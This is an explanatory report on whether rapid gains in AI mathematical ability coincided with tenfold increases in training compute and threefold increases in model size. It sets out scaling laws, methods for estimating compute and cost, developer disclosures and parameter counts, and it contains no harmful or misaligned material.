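# Would a fast jump in AI mathematics come with large increases in training compute and model size?

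## What the question asks, and how training compute and model size are measured

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text, and that developers then train further to answer questions, write code and reason. In 2025 the best of them failed most research-level mathematics problems. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures. Over those years, the computation used to train the leading models grew about fivefold each year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. The improvement in mathematics could have come from much bigger models, from better training methods, or from letting finished models work for longer on harder problems.

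Given a fast jump in AI's mathematical ability, how likely is it that the models behind it used far more training compute and had far more parameters than their predecessors? Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. This differs from asking whether a much larger training run would produce a jump. A tenfold larger run might improve a model's mathematics almost every time, even if most actual jumps come from changes that need less compute.

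### Working definitions

A fast jump is a gain made within one year that would have taken two years or more on the earlier trend. A large increase in compute means a final training run that uses at least ten times the compute of the previous generation's. A large increase in size means a model with at least three times as many total parameters as the previous generation's. These thresholds are conventions, but the size threshold roughly matches the compute threshold, because a developer who uses ten times the compute and divides it between model size and training data according to the standard scaling results gets a model about 3.2 times as large.

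Training compute grows quickly anyway, so some large increases will accompany a jump by coincidence. At fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in about 17 months. If a developer's generations come a year and a half apart, each one passes the tenfold threshold on trend alone, so a tenfold increase behind a jump is weak evidence that compute caused it. Comparing training runs is enough to show that a jump "came with" more compute, but showing that compute caused the jump requires some idea of what would have happened without the extra compute. That takes controlled experiments, or at least models that differ in compute and little else.

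The definitions refer to the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. The same was true of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they prepared to list their shares. A company could therefore produce a jump by multiplying its research compute while keeping its final runs the same size. That would count as a jump without a large increase in training compute. The allocation of compute is one of three quantities in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published so that outsiders could follow what happens before a release.

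### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the many other techniques in modern AI mostly use the intelligence that this one simple process produces.

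Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can often check an answer or a formal proof. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

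Training compute covers both stages, so published figures need checking to see whether they include both. In December 2026 Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The post also called the figure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which is one reason the question matters beyond mathematics.

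Inference means running the finished model. Inference compute can grow without any change to the model, because a user can allow a longer chain of reasoning or run thousands of copies on one problem.

### Counting parameters and operations

A simple rule gives the compute of a pretraining run:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, N is the number of active parameters (those each token passes through), and D is the number of tokens. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to process a token. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

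In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter, so active and total parameters are the same. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a dense model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so the rule's estimate is about an eighth too low.

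A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, would need 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²), or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train on 20 trillion tokens. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need twenty times as much compute for the same data.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) |
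|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, dense | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla, dense | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Invented mixture of experts | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Same, with three times the total parameters | 3 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Same total, more of it active, twice the data | 1 trillion | 250 billion | 40 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ |

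The last two rows show why compute and size need separate thresholds. In these hypothetical cases, one developer triples the model's size without using more training operations, while the other uses ten times as many operations without making the model larger. Adding experts had diminishing returns, at least in early work. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the computational benefit of routing tokens to experts seemed to shrink for very large models. Models that use this kind of routing had passed a trillion total parameters by 2021.

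Many developers disclose neither N nor D. Outsiders can still estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the usual fraction for large runs. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40%, and the range of 30–50% moves that from 2.6 to 4.3 × 10²⁵. This error is small compared with a tenfold threshold, and uncertainty about how many chips a company used, or for how long, matters much more.

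### Loss, and how to divide a compute budget

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.1 after "I really like", its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, or about 2.3. A better model that gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a loss of 2.3 means a perplexity of about 10, which is the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

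A model's loss depends on the text used to test it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. Those values can't be compared with another laboratory's results on different text. Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but also calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The omission is serious for mathematics because a model gets much of its practice at solving problems from reinforcement learning, after pretraining.

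In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model's loss falls as a power law of its size, so multiplying the size by a fixed factor lowers the loss by a fixed proportion. They advised developers to use most of any additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the training tokens. Developers followed this advice and trained several of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens each.

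Hoffmann and colleagues overturned it. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. With the budget fixed at C = 6ND, loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). α and β were nearly equal, so parameters and data should each grow as roughly the square root of compute. Ten times the compute then means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. The formula gave an exponent of 0.46 for parameters, and two other ways of analysing the runs gave 0.50 and 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to its experiments,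 which used the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model and included many very small models.

Chinchilla was trained with the same compute budget as Gopher, but it had a quarter of the parameters and used more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its score of 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, was more than seven points higher. Since compute was equal, the improvement came from how the budget was split between model size and data. Ranking the two models by parameter count alone would have put the weaker one first.

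*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original work, notes that other teams also found parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, though in one study higher-quality data called for fewer tokens per parameter. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why this ratio stays nearly constant, showing that the best ratio doesn't depend on compute when α equals β. With both exponents at 0.35, as in that derivation, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above E, and halving that loss takes roughly fifty times the compute. Scaling therefore reduces loss reliably, but large reductions require far more compute, and the formula doesn't relate a given fall in loss to the number of theorems proved.

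Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if training compute is all that matters. A trained model uses about 2N further operations for every token it reads or writes, and a popular model handles an enormous number of tokens. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) traces the idea of planning for this inference compute to 2023. The method is to train a small model on more data than the scaling laws recommend. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained to make them cheap to run. The invented mixture-of-experts model has 400 tokens per active parameter. A developer who overtrains models can raise training compute for several generations with little change in model size.

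Better methods also let a given amount of compute produce a more capable model, a gain researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and describes the resulting cut in the compute needed for a given capability as massive. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If training compute doubles while methods become five times as efficient, effective compute rises tenfold, but the doubling is well short of a large increase in training compute. Developing innovations also takes compute, which counts as part of a company's research compute. Among innovations that took significant resources, Barnett found that the compute needed to develop them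 doubled each year.

### Measuring mathematical ability

A single benchmark makes a poor yardstick for a jump, because scores bunch up near 0% while it is too hard and near 100% once it is too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that

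expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Training compute appears nowhere in it, so a researcher can compare the index with compute without arguing in a circle. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.

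A single overall score can hide differences between a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI therefore also calculates an index for mathematics alone, on the same scale. A model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, for example. The general index would understate a jump confined to mathematics. Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks, which inflates scores on both indexes.

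Epoch AI reports that the best score on the general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (Reasoning models work through a long chain of thought before they answer.) A fast jump means at least double that rate, or 28 points or more in a year, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The arrival of reasoning models was a borderline case. The rate of 14 points a year is more than double the 6 points a year that models without such reasoning had gained. But Epoch AI also fitted a single change of pace to the index, in April 2024, and found growth 90% faster afterwards, just short of double. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Training compute was rising throughout, so the timing is evidence for a change of method but not proof.

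FrontierMath tests research-level mathematics directly. Since a June 2026 update, it has had 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 very hard ones in Tier 4. Expert mathematicians wrote them, and all but twelve are unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable. Each Tier 4 problem changes a score on that tier by more than two percentage points. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

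A model taking the test can run Python code and must submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Only the answer is graded, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model can write a proof. Each attempt is limited to one million tokens, whereas researchers who set a model to work on an open conjecture can use as much compute as they like. For the hypothetical mixture-of-experts model, a million tokens would take about 10¹⁷ operations, a sixty-millionth of its training compute (not counting the extra computation that long texts require).

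### Scale, method and inference

A jump in AI mathematics could come from scale, method or inference. Scale means a larger final training run or a larger model. Method means getting more from the same training compute through better data, a better architecture or better reinforcement learning. Inference means using more computation when the model is used. The simplest evidence for inference is an unchanged model that solves more problems when it gets more tokens or attempts. To tell scale from method, a researcher needs models trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute, or by different recipes with the same amount. Developers seldom release such pairs, since a new generation usually changes both the compute and the recipe.

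Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because it can count as either scale or method. A developer who finds a better way to reward proofs without changing the size of the run has improved the method. If the same developer then does enough reinforcement learning to increase the run's total compute tenfold, that meets the definition of a large increase in compute, even if the pretrained model is the same and no parameters are added. The sources of improvement can also depend on each other. If long reasoning helps only in a model that reinforcement learning has taught to reason, then part of the gain from inference is due to training, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

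## How training compute and cost have grown

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval was four- to sixfold a year. Growth was nearly as fast before large language models dominated the field. In 2022, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable AI systems of all kinds had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It repeated the study in 2024 with many more models and recommended four- to fivefold a year as the baseline for projecting future growth.

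Training costs have risen more slowly, at about 3.5-fold a year. The number of operations per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.49-fold annual growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute, and cheaper operations account for the rest. In the 17 months it takes compute to grow tenfold, the cost of a training run grows about sixfold.

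Developers have enlarged their training runs by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the leading companies took a growing share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit for comparing AI hardware) at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Such growth can outpace world supply only while the leading companies can still increase their share.

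### How far off an estimate can be

Outsiders can estimate training compute from parameters and tokens, or from chips, time and utilisation (the fraction of peak speed achieved). Both methods multiply several uncertain numbers, so modest errors compound.

In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about model sizes on LessWrong, gave an example of how much compute estimates depend on guesses about a model's size and training data. He had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. That makes 78 trillion tokens, and 6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (78 × 10¹²) is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026, he lowered the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate fell fourfold although neither input changed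 by more than a factor of two. Lowering the parameter count also lowers the number of tokens, so it affects the estimate twice.

Reinforcement learning makes the hardware method less reliable because the model spends much of this stage generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. When Epoch AI compared developers' final runs with their research spending, it assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Applying a pretraining figure to a run dominated by reinforcement learning could easily overstate the number of operations by a factor of two.

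Estimates of training compute also depend on the number format. Chips of the H100's generation do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the same cluster may perform twice as many operations in the same time. If an analyst doesn't know the format, knows the number of chips only to within a factor of two, and allows utilisation anywhere from 15% to 35%, the highest estimate is about nine times the lowest.

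Actual errors can be larger still. Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data writes that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30 (Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). That is equivalent to just over two years of growth at the trend rate, and is three times the tenfold threshold for a large increase. Half of the models in Our World in Data's chart have no estimate. Most of these are frontier models, and they include almost every leading model of the past year. No company has published the compute of any model on Ritchie's timeline of leaders.

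A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than any single estimate because independent errors tend to cancel, although errors in the same direction do not. Epoch AI also has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend is much better established for the years before the jump in mathematics than during it.

The inputs of the hardware method also convert operations into money:

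cost = C / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, and the factor of 3,600 converts it to operations per hour. Epoch AI uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A price of $2 per chip-hour is realistic, because OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price and 15–35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 80 to 187 million chip-hours and costs $160–375 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation, and a company that owns its chips may pay less than the rental price.

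### The largest known runs

The table lists the largest training runs with public figures, and some recent Claude models for comparison. The calculated costs assume $2 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15–35%.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Not disclosed | Compute disclosed |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Not disclosed | Calculated from disclosed parameters and tokens |
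| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Over $100 million | Compute estimated; cost stated by OpenAI's chief executive |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $60–140 million | Compute disclosed; cost calculated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2025 | Under 10²⁶ | A few tens of millions of dollars | Both disclosed, without exact figures |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | $0.8–1.9 billion if rented | Compute estimated by Epoch AI; cost calculated |
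| Claude Opus 4 series (Anthropic) | 2025–26 | About 7 × 10²⁵ | Not disclosed | Nesov's guess |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 2026 | Perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ | Not disclosed | Nesov's working assumption |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Not disclosed | Upper limit disclosed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | No public figure | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The training compute of the largest known run grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2-fold a year. That rate is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020.

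In the middle of 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The hardware for a run of that size exists. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Someone may have trained such a model without publishing its size, or developers may have used their chips for other things.

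Anthropic gave the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, after he published an article on the new generation of models. The company told him that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Willison (2025) reproduced Mollick's note about this correction on his blog. The cost allows a more precise estimate of the compute. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million, the formula gives 0.8 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below 10²⁶.

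### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also stayed below that limit, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and many used considerably less compute. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan gave the figure on 4 December 2026 in his article on pacing AI development, and fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated it on X the same day. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

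"Most" allows exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely ones. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks the models below the limit include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5. Smaller models such as Haiku and Sonnet also count towards the majority. Anthropic may therefore have trained its strongest model of the year with several times 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement.

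The wording also covers only released models. Another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic had three unreleased internal models between August and November 2026, and that the last scored well above anything the company had released.

Developers can also improve a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability this way, from the pretrained model behind Mythos 5. If so, counting only Opus 4.8's own training compute would leave out the larger run that produced the stronger model.

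Even with these exceptions, the disclosure shows that a developer could advance the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The fivefold trend tracks the models that use the most compute, and in 2026 those were not always the most capable. A jump in the ability of one company's models therefore might not appear in the trend.

The disclosure is much weaker evidence about how fast compute is growing. If outsiders had overestimated the compute of every Claude model by the same factor, their estimate of the growth rate would still be right. 10²⁶ FLOP is five to twelve times the calculated figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On trend, compute would have grown about eightfold between that model's release in February 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic's training runs could therefore have grown at close to the usual rate, from a lower starting point than outsiders assumed,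 and still have stayed under the limit.

Other developers may need more compute for the same result. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. The low figures also support a policy proposal by Anthropic. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state AI safety laws, use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for their obligations, and since June 2026 the company has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵. But publishing the figures puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, since competitors can learn from them, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

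Better methods can bring a model under the limit without making it weaker. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that methods available later in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. A new model as good as Fable 5 would then need only about 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan expects such gains to continue. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. This is a forecast, but Kaplan can see the training compute and results of models that outsiders can't.

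### What the money and the compute go to

A single run rarely has its own accounts, so the best evidence on costs comes from whole companies. Epoch AI assembled figures for three developers. Those for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share-listing documents, while those for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain. As shares of total expenses, they are:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
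|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff costs made up 25–28% of combined spending on staff and research compute. That probably overstates staff's share of model development costs, because some employees do other work.

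Electricity is a small part of the cost. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. Running at full capacity all year would have used about 10 terawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $0.8 billion, or 5% of OpenAI's reported cloud bill. If electricity is also 5% of the two Chinese companies' non-staff costs, their spending is roughly a quarter on staff, 4% on electricity and 70% on chips, other equipment and buildings. The cost of a training run therefore depends mostly on the price of chip time.

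Anthropic's compute budget has grown much faster than its final training runs could explain. The company recorded $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*).

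A final training run of 10²⁶ operations is a small part of such a budget. If just over half of the first-half spending went to research and development, that was about $4.5 billion, and a run costing $160–375 million would be 4–8% of it. Even if the whole run were reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the lowest figure in Epoch AI's range, it would cost $1.1 billion, or about a quarter of the research and development spending.

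The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data, trial runs of reinforcement learning and models that are never released. Anthropic has published only part of this breakdown. During one week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), but those figures don't separate final runs from experiments. The clearest evidence on that split is still OpenAI's spending in 2024, when final runs took a minority of research compute.

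A modest final training run can depend on a large amount of research compute. Suppose a developer tests 500 ideas, each in an experiment that uses 10²⁴ operations, for a total of 5 × 10²⁶. Most of the ideas fail, but the successful ones together cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, so a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations now takes 10²⁶. This saves 2 × 10²⁶ operations per model, so the experiments save compute overall only if the methods go into three or more such models. Someone who looked only at the final run would see a better method and a smaller training run, but would miss most of the compute behind them.

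This is why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he thinks that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

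With the same amount of labour, quadrupling research compute makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents in the equation behind this estimate are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on that equation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them, and that the extra compute explains part of the acceleration. He puts AI's share below half.

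Ritchie points out that progress driven by compute is limited by how fast companies can build chip factories, data centres and power grids, while progress driven by know-how faces far fewer limits. But if know-how comes from running many experiments, those physical limits also slow the discovery of better methods. They slow a competitor who learns the methods afterwards much less, because that competitor needs only enough chips for the final training run.

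## How many parameters frontier models have

Training compute has climbed steadily for years, but the size of the leading models grew about 15,000-fold between 2018 and 2023, fell sharply in 2024, and has since grown again. Most of the recent figures are estimates. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret. OpenAI's main American rivals rarely publish theirs.

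### Growth, shrinkage and renewed growth

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later. Models much larger than that did not fit in one chip's memory during training, so developers had to spread them over many chips. They gave each chip a slice of every layer or a group of whole layers, according to *How Language Models Have Scaled*. In 2019, Megatron-LM reached 8.3 billion parameters and T5 reached 11 billion. GPT-3 reached 175 billion in 2020. Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022, according to the data site Dataku. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the usual figures are 1.8 trillion total parameters and about 280 billion active ones, though OpenAI has never confirmed them.

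On that trend, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Open-weight models, whose size anyone can check, had shrunk too. Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall. Willison, in *Smaller, Cheaper, Faster, Sober*, had already relayed the observation that the best models were converging on GPT-4's abilities and competing on speed and price.

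Erdil's main explanation is demand after ChatGPT, which made serving users a large part of a model's lifetime cost and led developers to smaller, overtrained models. Meta's Llama 3 70B was the same size as Llama 2 70B but used about seven times the training compute. Developers also distilled large models into small ones, and reasoning models made cheap, fast tokens more valuable because these models write many tokens that the user never reads. The one-time switch to Chinchilla's scaling laws also favoured smaller models.

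Hardware also affected model size. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model of GPT-4's reported size would fill nearly three such servers before storing any of its users' text. Nvidia's GB200 racks, which came into wide use in 2025, have about 14 terabytes each.

Erdil expected the next generation to return to GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it, but OpenAI first released the large GPT-4.5 in early 2025, then built GPT-5 by doing much more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) on a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the choice to competition and lack of time, since post-training is harder to scale up on larger, newer models. OpenAI's best model thus became both smaller and more capable. Estimates put the leading models of 2026 at several trillion parameters.

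### Models with published sizes

Some developers do publish their models' sizes.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2026 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
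| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | 2026 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 3.6% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than any of these, with 1.6 trillion total parameters. The largest open-weight models have roughly quadrupled in total parameters since 2024, while their active parameters have fallen by about a factor of ten.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 34.7 billion active parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 512 experts and sends each token to eight of them. Microsoft pretrained the model on 33.55 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion). The model has 2.4 times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but a twelfth as many active parameters, and it took less than a fifth of the pretraining compute. Microsoft deliberately overtrained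 it, using nearly 1,000 tokens per active parameter, to keep it compact for heavy use. It scores 97% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

### Estimating size from price and speed

A model has to read its parameters from memory each time it generates a token, so a smaller model runs faster on the same chips and costs less to serve. Erdil used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served it at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran no faster than 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Assuming that an H200 chip cost $3 an hour, Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply OpenAI could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size fitted the observed speed and price, which gives roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor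 of two. Any error in the unconfirmed figure for GPT-4's size would also carry over to it.

Input prices give a simpler estimate, because processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and cost $10 per million input tokens. If Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, as Nesov guessed, processing a million tokens would take 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed would need about 0.9 hours, or about $1.80 at $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic's gross margin would then be 82%. Nesov's own calculation, in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, gave margins of 83–89% for his guesses about Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

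This method is limited because nobody outside the company knows the margin on a given model. The same $10 price is consistent with 2.1 trillion active parameters at a 70% margin and 0.7 trillion at 90%. Anthropic charged $25 for the earlier Mythos Preview, and its successor's lower price could reflect newer chips or a thinner margin as easily as a smaller model. Price is also a poor guide to total parameters, since inactive experts add almost nothing to the computation per token.

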